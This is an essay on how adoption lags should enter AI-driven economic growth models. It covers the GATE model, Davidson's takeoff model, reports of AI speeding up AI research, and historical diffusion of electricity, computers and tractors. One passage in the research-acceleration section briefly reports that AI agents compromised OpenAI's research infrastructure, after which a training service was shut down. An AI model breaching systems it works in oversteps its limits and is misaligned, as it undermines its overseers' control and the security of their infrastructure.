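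Allianz's AI agents were already processing claims in 2025, so the default automation function seems to start too late. An adoption lag fitted to it would include that error. A better test would hold AI investment at its actual level, replace the automation function with direct measurements of what AI can do, and check whether actual output falls short of the model's prediction. A shortfall would suggest slow adoption, or smaller gains than expected from the tasks firms had automated.

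Slow adoption is only one possible explanation for the gap in investment. Investors may also doubt that AI will ever do most tasks. In *GATE*, doubt accounts for most of the fall in investment from 24% to 15% of world output, since the R&D wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025. A 50% chance of full automation is still generous, and a planner who put it at 5% would presumably spend much less. If doubt is holding investors back, spending should jump when AI passes a test they expected it to fail, before customers change how they work. Interest rates also provide evidence, because people who expected to be far richer soon would save less and borrow more, pushing rates up. Low rates would suggest that people don't expect growth like *GATE*'s, but wouldn't show whether they doubt the technology or its adoption.

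Alternatively, AI companies may create a great deal of value but keep little of it because rivals copy their methods or force prices down. Their customers would then report large gains while the AI companies earned modest revenue. If adoption is slow, the customers' gains and the AI companies' revenue should both be small. The weak productivity effects in US data fit slow adoption better, though they also fit AI that isn't yet good enough. *GATE*'s R&D wedge is a poor test of whether AI companies keep little of the value they create, because it lowers the perceived return on research but not on hardware.

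The automation function may also be too steep, or may cover tasks that software cannot do alone. When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it partly attributed the unrealistic investment to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried other settings in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. By default, the FLOP gap is 55% of the distance between the largest training run so far and full automation. Fradkin reduced this to 40%, which makes automation start later and then rise more steeply, and the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could change the results so much. Even with the highest training requirement the website accepts, Benzell got world growth of 10% in 2030.

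Trials can distinguish an over-optimistic automation function from slow adoption. The problem is capability if AI fails at insurance claims even when a willing insurer gives it the data and tools it needs, and slow adoption if AI succeeds there but other insurers still don't use it.

The planner is a further source of error. It can move a quarter of world output into AI within a year because it needs no lenders and has no competitors, while real companies have to finance their investment. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the five companies' capital spending in 2026 should exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, and that they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private credit. Benzell would replace the planner's saving decisions with a saving rate set by users.

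If finance is the limit, easier credit should raise investment quickly and new data centres should fill up as soon as they open, whereas slow adoption should leave capacity idle. So far there are more signs of shortage than of idle capacity. Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for memory chips and very fast growth at AI companies, even though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Apparently, a few heavy users can keep data centres busy while most of the economy has hardly started using AI.

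### How an expected delay lowers investment today

Slow adoption can reduce investment before it happens, because investors who expect it will spend less now. Suppose a server earns a steady return from the day customers start using it. If they start τ years late, its value falls to

$$\frac{V(\tau)}{V(0)}=e^{-(r+\delta)\tau}$$

of what it would have been, where r is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which the server wears out. With *GATE*'s default rates of 5% and 30%, a two-year wait halves the server's value, and a five-year wait removes 83% of it. Better software doesn't wear out in the model, so a five-year wait costs it only 22%. Investors who expect a long delay should therefore put off buying hardware and carry on funding research.

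The actual investment boom is largely in hardware. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical AI training campus. The companies buying it evidently expect to use it soon, so fear of slow adoption has not stopped them from spending $800 billion a year, though it may explain why nobody is spending a further $20 trillion.

A delay in adoption also lowers the value of reaching full automation sooner. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and adoption is immediate, having it a year earlier is worth about $50 trillion. With a ten-year adoption lag, that gain arrives ten years later and is worth about $30 trillion today, discounted at 5% a year. The discount is steeper if people are getting richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. If consumption per head grows by 10% a year, *GATE*'s defaults imply a discount rate of 19.5% (5%,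 plus 10% multiplied by the model's risk-aversion setting of 1.45), which reduces the gain to about $7 trillion. Some barriers end on a date that doesn't depend on AI progress. If a licensing law will keep a task closed to AI until 2040, developing AI that can do the task in 2031 instead of 2032 adds no value.

A modeler therefore has to include a lag in the planner's decision as well as in the production function. Adding it only to the production function would produce a simulated economy that spends $25 trillion a year on AI but leaves much of that AI unused.

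### The case for more frictions and the risk of forcing the answer

Some critics say that *GATE* omits the regulatory, legal and social frictions that matter most for the next few years. Benzell wants the model to have a setting for occupational licensing, regulation and safety checks that would change how easily computing power leads to automation. He and Fradkin both think very powerful AI is likely, but they put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and studying the model barely changed their estimates. They point to factors that could still limit growth after such AI arrives, including housing, clinical trials, politics and patients' willingness to let robots operate on them. Benzell guesses that AI could take over about a quarter of all work without new physical equipment, and firms would have to hand over nearly all of that work at once to produce 20% growth.

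Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model omits the spread of technology through the economy, but say that each bottleneck they add to moderate its results increases the risk of forcing it to produce a result they wanted, so they made the existing frictions optional. They also note that some AI researchers consider the model too cautious. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer argues that the model's assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people, and finds even its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the reviewer's own median forecast.

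A modeler could tune a model to produce almost any growth figure and find a published forecast to support it. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) found forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth that ranged from 0.1% to 30%. Modelers still have good reason to include an adoption lag, because a model without one assumes a lag of zero, which is as specific as any other number and has less evidence behind it. They can avoid forcing the result by setting the lag from data on how firms adopt technology, before looking at its effect on growth.

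The model's errors may not cancel out, even though critics fault it from both sides. AI that speeds up research could bring full capability forward by several years while licensing laws still kept AI out of hospitals and courts. A model that left out both effects might get the average growth rate about right but would be wrong about when AI becomes capable and how long people wait for the benefits.

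## Which parts of the economy are slow to adopt

An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost as soon as training ends. A hospital has to wait for the model's release, then sign a contract and often get regulatory approval. A growth model that assumes the same adoption lag for both will be wrong about at least one of them. An error in the lag for AI research distorts the forecast of how fast AI improves, while an error in the lag for hospitals and other employers mostly distorts the forecast of output.

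### Two adoption shares

The remedy is to split the realised automation share in two. Let a<sub>R</sub> be the share of AI research tasks that AI performs, and a<sub>Y</sub> the share it performs in all other production. Neither can exceed what AI is able to do in that sector:

$$a_R(t)\le f_R(t),\qquad a_Y(t)\le f_Y(t)$$

Effective compute grows faster when a<sub>R</sub> is higher. In Davidson's simplified production function, the growth of compute then adds

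$$0.5\times a_Y\times g(a_R)$$

to the growth of output, where g is the growth rate of effective compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 100% a year if AI companies adopt their own AI quickly and 60% if they adopt it slowly. Suppose also that AI performs either 60% or 20% of cognitive tasks in the rest of the economy. The last column shows how long effective compute takes to grow 10,000-fold, which is Davidson's best guess for the FLOP gap between the 20% and 100% marks.

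| AI research | Rest of the economy | Added to output growth | Years to full capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 30% a year | 9 |
| Fast | Slow | 10% a year | 9 |
| Slow | Fast | 18% a year | 15 |
| Slow | Slow | 6% a year | 15 |

Slow adoption outside AI research greatly reduces output but does not change the date of full capability. Slow adoption within AI research reduces output less at first, but it delays full capability by six years, and the output loss grows because f<sub>Y</sub> also rises more slowly.

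A modeler who uses a single friction can only move between the top and bottom rows. Suppose AI is adding 10% a year because research adopts it quickly and everyone else adopts it slowly. A modeler who scaled both sectors down together to match that 10% would forecast full capability about four years too late.

Chip design and manufacturing fit neither sector well. They raise effective compute, as AI research does, but a chip factory may adopt AI more like other heavy industry. A more careful model would give them a share of their own.

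### Davidson's reply to his critics

Critics objected to the Full Takeoff Model's assumption that workers can be reassigned instantly. Davidson agreed that delays would slow takeoff, but he expected them to matter more in the general economy than in AI research. AI might automate a trucker's entire job, and the trucker would then have to find another occupation. In AI research, he expected AI to automate parts of each job, so a researcher who no longer has to write code could spend that time on experiments. He thought that modeling these delays better would change his capability forecast little, because most of the acceleration in it comes from research on chips and software.

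His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* adds that AI companies have strong reasons to use their best systems themselves. Since he also expects little delay from regulation there, he thinks the use of AI in research will keep close to what AI can do. For the whole economy he guesses about three years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years for actual deployment to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. (This assumes that people keep control of the AI.)

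Other experts expect a far longer wait. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. The wording of the questions can shift such forecasts by ten to fifteen years, so the 69-year gap is only a rough guide to the adoption lag.

Davidson also guessed that using AI to automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in research would speed up progress about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Most of that gain would come from freeing researchers to work on the remaining tasks, which alone would raise their output 1.25 times in the first case and 1.67 times in the second. In his simulations, automation shortens the capability takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Blocking it completely would turn a three-year takeoff into one of seven or eight years, which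 gives a rough upper limit on how much slow adoption in research could lengthen the takeoff.

### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI's researchers have adopted AI agents very quickly. In mid-August, the median researcher's use of coding agents was worth more than $600 a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By October it was $2,400, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarised a second OpenAI report. Some of the increase reflects a move to more expensive models. Until June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday.

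Agents also finish a larger share of the tasks researchers give them. In October they completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase may not be due to capability alone.

The 46% counts only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it is not a value for a<sub>R</sub>. If researchers delegated half of their tasks, agents would be completing 23% of all tasks unaided. The success rate ranges from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Very little of what agents produce is high-level planning. People still choose the research priorities, which fits Davidson's picture of AI taking over parts of a researcher's job.

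Research has frictions too, but so far they have lasted weeks rather than years. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

Heavy use doesn't prove faster progress. The best evidence on progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. On a benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but 1.4 times with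 all developers included.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times, which matches Davidson's figure for research with 40% of its cognitive tasks automated. The match is suggestive at best, because his figure describes research progress and METR's describes benchmark scores. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

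Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers must be working to double the pace. Capability depends on training compute as well as on software. If each had supplied half of earlier progress and compute kept its old pace, software progress would have to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple formula it is proportional to

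$$\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

so with the same computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If she is right, a tenfold increase in effective labour buys only a doubling of progress, because computing power limits the rest.

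In October, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some components of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

That 88% would be compatible with a large speed-up or a small one. Suppose the other 12% of changes need no human time. The same staff can then make about 4.5 times as many changes if people spend a quarter of their former time on each change they touch, but only about 1.3 times as many if they spend 90% of it. To estimate the speed-up, a modeler needs the human hours per change, and even those cover only the coding part of research.

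In a late November interview, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Argon was one of those releases, so the interview is hard to reconcile with the October report. The interview included no figure for the speed-up, so the October report deserves more weight, although it may already be out of date.

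Davidson's reply holds up fairly well against this evidence. The AI companies' researchers took up agents within months, while productivity data for the wider economy show little effect. These researchers also get the newest systems first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer once its unreleased models are counted, and other firms cannot adopt those. But fast adoption produced a measured doubling at one company and no significant speed-up at another, so modelers should try a range of values for the gain from adoption as well as for the lag. The evidence covers only research at AI companies. Davidson's forecast also depends on chip designers and chip factories, which may not have adopted AI as fast.

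### How slow adoption elsewhere can slow AI itself

Firms that use less AI pay AI companies less, and AI companies with less revenue can buy less computing power. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy can therefore hold back capability, although the table of four cases assumed no such effect. Cotra's formula suggests that this effect matters, because quick adoption inside AI companies cannot replace computing power.

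Davidson's model includes this link only loosely, because its investment "wake-up" doesn't depend on whether AI companies earn a profit. He calls this a significant weakness and accepts that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to pay for training runs much above $5 billion.

OpenAI's accounts give some indication of how strong the link is. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Revenue from customers therefore covered 48% of its adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion, and the rest had to come from investors, lenders or cash reserves.

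Let S be total spending, R revenue and σ the share of spending that revenue covers. Let θ be the percentage change in outside funding that follows a 1% change in revenue. Then

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S}=\big[\sigma+(1-\sigma)\,\theta\big]\,\frac{\Delta R}{R}$$

If slow adoption halves OpenAI's revenue, spending falls by 24% when outside funding stays the same (θ = 0) and by 50% when funders cut back in proportion (θ = 1). If funders made up the whole shortfall, spending would not fall.

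If training compute falls by the same percentage as total spending, the delay is modest. On *GATE*'s trend of 100,000-fold growth per decade, a 24% cut delays training compute by about three months and a 50% cut by about seven. Experiments would also have less computing power. By Cotra's formula, software progress would be 13% slower with the 24% cut and 29% slower with the 50% cut, for as long as the shortfall lasted.

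A lasting fall in the growth rate of training compute causes a longer delay than a single cut. Training compute takes eight years to grow 10,000-fold if it grows 3.2-fold a year, as on *GATE*'s trend, and ten years if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

In the short run, slow adoption might even help research, because an AI company would probably run experiments on the chips that customers weren't using, at least until it had to pay for the next data centre. OpenAI saw something similar in August, when new security rules restricted Astra, its most capable class of models. The computing power allocated to certain training work on those models fell by 59% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the decline.

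Funders who keep paying regardless of sales therefore roughly halve the effect of lost revenue on OpenAI's spending. Lost AI revenue affects spending even less at the large technology companies that build most of the data centres, because they can draw on advertising, software and other businesses. In 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh's five companies were due to invest about twenty times OpenAI's annualised third-quarter revenue, though they too increasingly depend on outside finance.

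θ is also unlikely to stay constant. Investors tolerate losses because they expect revenue later, so they may ignore a few weak quarters and then cut funding by more than sales have fallen. A model with a fixed θ of zero would miss that cut. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though the company says it is growing rapidly. If sales have stalled, the terms of OpenAI's next fundraising may soon give modelers one of their first direct observations of θ.

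## How long electricity, computers and other technologies took

AI has been in general use too briefly to show how long the slow parts of the economy will take to adopt it. Modelers therefore estimate the lag from older technologies, most often from the electrification of American factories. Estimates from that one case can range from one year to more than forty, depending on which events the modeler chooses as the start and end of the lag.

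### Electric motors in American factories

A factory in 1880 usually ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the constraints this imposed. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

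Electric motors began driving factory machines in about 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. In the 1890s some moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could then switch off idle groups, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of production costs.

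The large gains came with unit drive, which gives every machine its own motor. With no shafts overhead, a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work, run cranes under any part of the roof and let in more light. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had adopted electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. (Manufacturers with disappointing results were probably less eager to report them.)

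*The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) made this history the standard example of a delayed payoff. Engineers clearly saw electricity's potential by 1900, but manufacturing productivity barely responded until the early 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations. The table uses Devine's figures, with growth rates calculated from his productivity indexes.

| Decade | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
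|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | under 5% to 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | +72% | +52% |

Atack and Bateman's horsepower counts in *Power in manufacturing* give slightly higher shares, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. By either count, electricity's share rose about as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s, but output per hour grew six times as much in the 1920s. A modeler who treated electricity's share as the realised automation share would have expected much of the gain in output per hour a decade too early.

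Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. David points out that scrapping a steam-powered plant that still worked made no sense, so the best electric factories appeared first in industries with booming demand, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Elsewhere, owners added motors to the existing shafts and left the old equipment in place as idle capacity, which helps explain the fall in output per unit of capital. Architects and engineers had to learn, one site at a time, how to design the new factories. Rivals could copy what they learned, which weakened the incentive to invest in learning it.

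Unit drive also needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers still built most machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines to individual motors. Nobody counted the factories that used unit drive, so Devine infers from engineering debates, machine designs and the supply of electricity that it became the most common method only after the First World War. Some owners never switched, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

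David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add two causes from outside the factory. The real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially from 1914–17. The end of mass immigration from Europe then helped to raise industrial wages, which were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices after 1920 than a decade earlier. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but either electricity or wages could be that cause. David's comparison across industries links about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity.

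Britain built its national grid later and then electrified faster, with the American example to copy. By the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as those in the United States. However, productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37, a smaller gain than the American one. David and Wright suspect that differences in schooling and management explain much of the gap.

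More recent research suggests that electricity benefited adopters sooner than earlier work had claimed. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses county-level data on American industries from 1890 to 1940. It compares industries with different energy needs, at different distances from early hydroelectric plants, and finds that labour productivity rose quickly and stayed higher. Firms also quickly changed how they organised work. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron) tracks individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and finds that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't.

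These results are compatible with a slow national payoff if most factories adopted electricity late and then benefited quickly. Factories near an early hydroelectric plant had cheap power years before the rest, so their experience doesn't show that others could have benefited as early. If the newer studies are right, most of the delay came before a factory adopted electricity, and less of it came between adoption and payoff than David's account suggests, so a modeler should put more of the delay before adoption.

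### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as Solow's paradox. David answered that it was too early to expect much. The microprocessor was about twenty years old in 1990, as the central power station had been in 1900. David and Wright later added that computing equipment had supplied 1.5% or less of the services of American business equipment in 1979, and about 14% by 1990. By that measure, computerisation of the economy in the late 1980s had gone roughly as far as electrification of factories had at the start of the century.

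Growth in output per hour in American private business rose soon afterwards, from about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s to about 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the increase to information technology, including more efficient production of computers. Productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

The surge began about 25 years after the microprocessor appeared, compared with 40 years for electricity. That fits David's account, but it was not much of a test because he had given no date. Part of the gain also came from making computers, so the timing is weak evidence of how long other firms took to use them well.

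Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as expected from their cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to the time firms needed to make complementary changes, such as adopting new procedures and dividing decisions differently between managers and staff. Accounts mostly omit spending on these changes, but a growth model has to treat it as investment. Because the data covered only eight years, the study could not show whether the gains kept growing beyond seven years.

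David expected firms to find it harder, in one respect, to reorganise around computers than around motors. An old factory eventually wears out and its owner has to build something new, but a firm can go on patching its records and procedures indefinitely. An insurer with a forty-year-old claims system, for example, has no deadline for redesigning the work around AI.

### Adoption lags across countries

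Electricity and computers are two cases, and the evidence on both is mostly American. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention (47 in their 2008 draft). In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years.

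Neither estimate requires a record of when a country first used the technology. The researchers infer the date from the shape of the curve that its use follows. In their model, each technology improves through a stream of new versions. Soon after a technology arrives, each new version adds a lot to its usefulness, so use grows quickly, but growth then settles to a steady trend. In simplified form, for a technology invented in year τ,

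$$\ln(\text{use}_t)=b+(\text{trend and income terms})+\beta(\mu-1)\ln(t-\tau-D)$$

where D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The parameters β and μ set how sharply the curve bends and are the same in every country. The last term adds β(μ − 1)/(t − τ − D) to the annual growth rate, which is four times as much five years after arrival as twenty years after. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. The intercept b, after a correction for the lag, shows how intensively the country uses the technology in the long run.

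The method works only if the data include the bend in the adoption curve, because a straight line is consistent with any starting date. Of 1,841 combinations of country and technology, 65% gave estimates that Comin and Mestieri considered plausible and precise. They could not reject the assumption of a common curvature for 94% of the combinations.

Some of their results appear below. Intensity is the average for the countries in the sample, relative to 17 rich, mostly Western countries.

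| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption lags have shortened everywhere, most of all in poorer countries. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach rich countries and 79 years to reach the rest. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years.

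The gap in intensity, by contrast, widened. In countries outside the rich group, the trend falls from 55% of the rich countries' intensity for a technology invented in 1820 to 33% for one invented in 1920. The year of invention explains only 11% of the variation, however, and the relative intensity for computers and the internet is higher than the trend predicts. Still, Comin and Mestieri find that differences in intensity account for the divergence of incomes between the two groups in the twentieth century, whereas differences in lags mattered more in the nineteenth.

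A growth model that includes only an arrival lag would miss lasting gaps in how intensively a technology is used, which act more like a ceiling than a delay and mattered more in the recent past. It might also get the shape of the adoption curve wrong. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the usual logistic S-curve once the data include how much each user uses them. For example, the share of insurers that have bought an AI system may follow an S-curve even if the share of claims the system handles does not.

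The average adoption lag of 42 years is a poor choice for a model of AI. It measures the time until a technology first arrives in a country, and it gives a small poor country the same weight as the United States, which matters far more to world output. Extending the trend for rich countries to a technology invented in 2022 still gives a lag of about eight years, whereas chatbots reached most rich countries within months. The arrival lag for AI delivered over the internet is close to zero, but how intensively firms will use it remains uncertain.

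The measured lag also depends on which date is chosen for the invention. Comin and Mestieri date the internet to 1983, but its predecessor, ARPANET, began in 1969. Counting from then would raise the average lag from 6 years to 20. AI has no agreed starting date either. A modeler could count from the first neural networks in the 1950s, the language-model designs of 2017 or ChatGPT in 2022.

### Tractors and the case against frictions

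American farmers also appear to have been slow to adopt the tractor. They had tractors in 1910, and a typical one was about as cheap in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but rapid adoption came only after 1940. Farms kept more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. According to calculations in one earlier study, for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one.

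Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, modelled this history by assuming that farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year at that year's prices. Farmers in the model can rent any machine, need no time to learn, and pay nothing to switch. The researchers entered the actual prices, wages and interest rates for 1910–1960, along with an index of tractor quality based on the features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955. The model produced an S-shaped adoption curve close to the real one.

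Changes in tractor quality and farm wages drive the result. Tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 while the price stayed stable, so farmers got much more for their money. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they became expensive to use only when wages rose. The model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and far too few if quality is held at its 1910 level.

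Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve over decades because a technology only slowly becomes worth buying, even if every user adopts it at the right moment. This is a serious problem for treating historical lags as a measure of friction.

The study is less conclusive about whether farmers faced no frictions. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters so that the model would match the use of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity so that the model matched output throughout. Its success is therefore mainly in matching the path of tractor and horse use between those dates. They also smoothed the prices over five years, and acknowledge that this partly stands in for the adjustment costs they left out. A model with modest frictions and slightly different parameters might fit equally well. They leave open how far the result applies to other technologies.

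Gross offers a related explanation in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*. Early tractors could do only some kinds of fieldwork. They spread rapidly for those uses, but wider adoption had to wait for more versatile designs. A single adoption lag for tractors therefore combines farmers who were slow to buy with those still waiting for a suitable machine.

Much of the slow adoption of electricity can be read the same way, since power was expensive until about 1917, machine tools needed a new design, and wages jumped after the war. Old factories are a harder case. An owner who keeps a working steam plant is maximising profit, so the delay is not a market failure and would not contradict Manuelli and Seshadri's general approach. For modelling AI, the delay still counts as a friction because it postpones the use of a technology that already works, and a model without old factories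 would leave it out.

### Which part of a historical lag applies to AI

Compute-based models already calculate when AI becomes good and cheap enough for a task, so adding a full historical lag, measured from a technology's first appearance, would count that wait twice. Suppose the first crude AI for a task appears in 2025, becomes good and cheap enough in 2035, and is in general use by 2040. The full lag is 15 years. A model that correctly predicted the 2035 date and then added 15 years would put general use in 2050, ten years too late. It should add only the five years from 2035 to 2040.

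Wages create a similar problem. They affected how quickly both tractors and motors spread, and growth models calculate wages internally. When AI takes over some tasks, firms have more reason to automate the remaining ones if workers on them become scarce and expensive, and less reason if displaced workers crowd into a few occupations and wages there fall, as farm wages did in the early 1930s. A fixed adoption lag taken from a period of rising wages would be too short where wages fall.

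A modeler should therefore measure the adoption lag from when the technology became worth using for the typical user. Counting from the first factory motor in 1883, electricity took about 35 years to supply half of factory power and 46 years to supply 78%, by which time the reorganised factory had spread widely. Counting from the arrival of cheap power in about 1917, it took about one year to reach half and 12 years to reach 78%. Neither starting date is quite right. Some factories profited from motors well before 1917, and growing demand from factories was one reason power became cheap. But most of the famous forty years seems to have been spent making electricity better and cheaper.

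The length of an adoption lag depends as much on where the measurement ends as on where it starts, and published figures use several end points. Comin and Mestieri's lag ends when a technology reaches a country, roughly at first use. Other studies measure the time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption. Manuelli and Seshadri cite an average of 15 years for one group of 21 innovations, and 15 to 30 years for most of another group of 265. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, while steam locomotives took 54. These figures measure the spread across users, so they exclude both the wait before first use and the further years a firm needs to reorganise. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's five to seven years is a better guide to the time needed for reorganisation.

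For AI in a rich country, these measures suggest a lag near zero before first use. They suggest that the spread across firms would take 15 to 30 years at the slow end, because that range includes time spent waiting for better and cheaper versions. At the fast end, the tractor study suggests almost no lag beyond what the model already produces. Firms also need time to reorganise, but this overlaps with the spread, because early adopters redesign their work while others are still deciding whether to buy. Adding the two together would therefore overstate the delay for the whole economy.

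All these numbers come from technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 technologies are representative of everything invented in the period, but they chose major technologies with data from many countries, and a failed invention leaves no such data. Suppose half of all new technologies reach general use after 20 years and the other half never do. A data set of successes would show a lag of 20 years and nearly full adoption, even though a new technology has only an even chance of reaching general use. AI as a whole has clearly caught on, so this bias matters little for the broad forecast, but it matters more for particular uses, such as settling insurance claims without a human handler, some of which will never become common.

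Comin and Mestieri's filtering, by contrast, pushes the average up. They discard an estimate if it implies that a country adopted a technology well before it was invented, or if the lag is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both rules remove mainly short lags, so the true average may be below 42 years.

Measured adoption lags for recent technologies can be too short, because slow adopters may not have adopted yet. The underlying data set appeared in 2009, so a technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than 26 years. This limit could explain part of the apparent shortening of lags. The effect is probably small for the internet, since nearly every country had it by 2009, but it would be large for AI, because only its earliest users can be observed so far.

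## Writing an adoption lag into the model

Modelers add an adoption lag to a growth model with an equation that converts the capability share, f(t), into the realised automation share, a(t). The production function then uses a(t) in place of f(t). The lag can take the form of a fixed delay, an S-curve or a cost threshold. The choice of form can matter as much as the length of the lag, because the three equations respond differently when AI progress speeds up.

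### A fixed delay

With a fixed delay of D years,

$$a(t)=f(t-D)$$

so every task enters production exactly D years after AI becomes able to do it. Suppose that output would otherwise grow at a steady rate g, so that Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>. The delayed economy produces what the other produced D years earlier:

$$Y_D(t)=Y_0\,e^{g(t-D)}=e^{-gD}\,Y(t)$$

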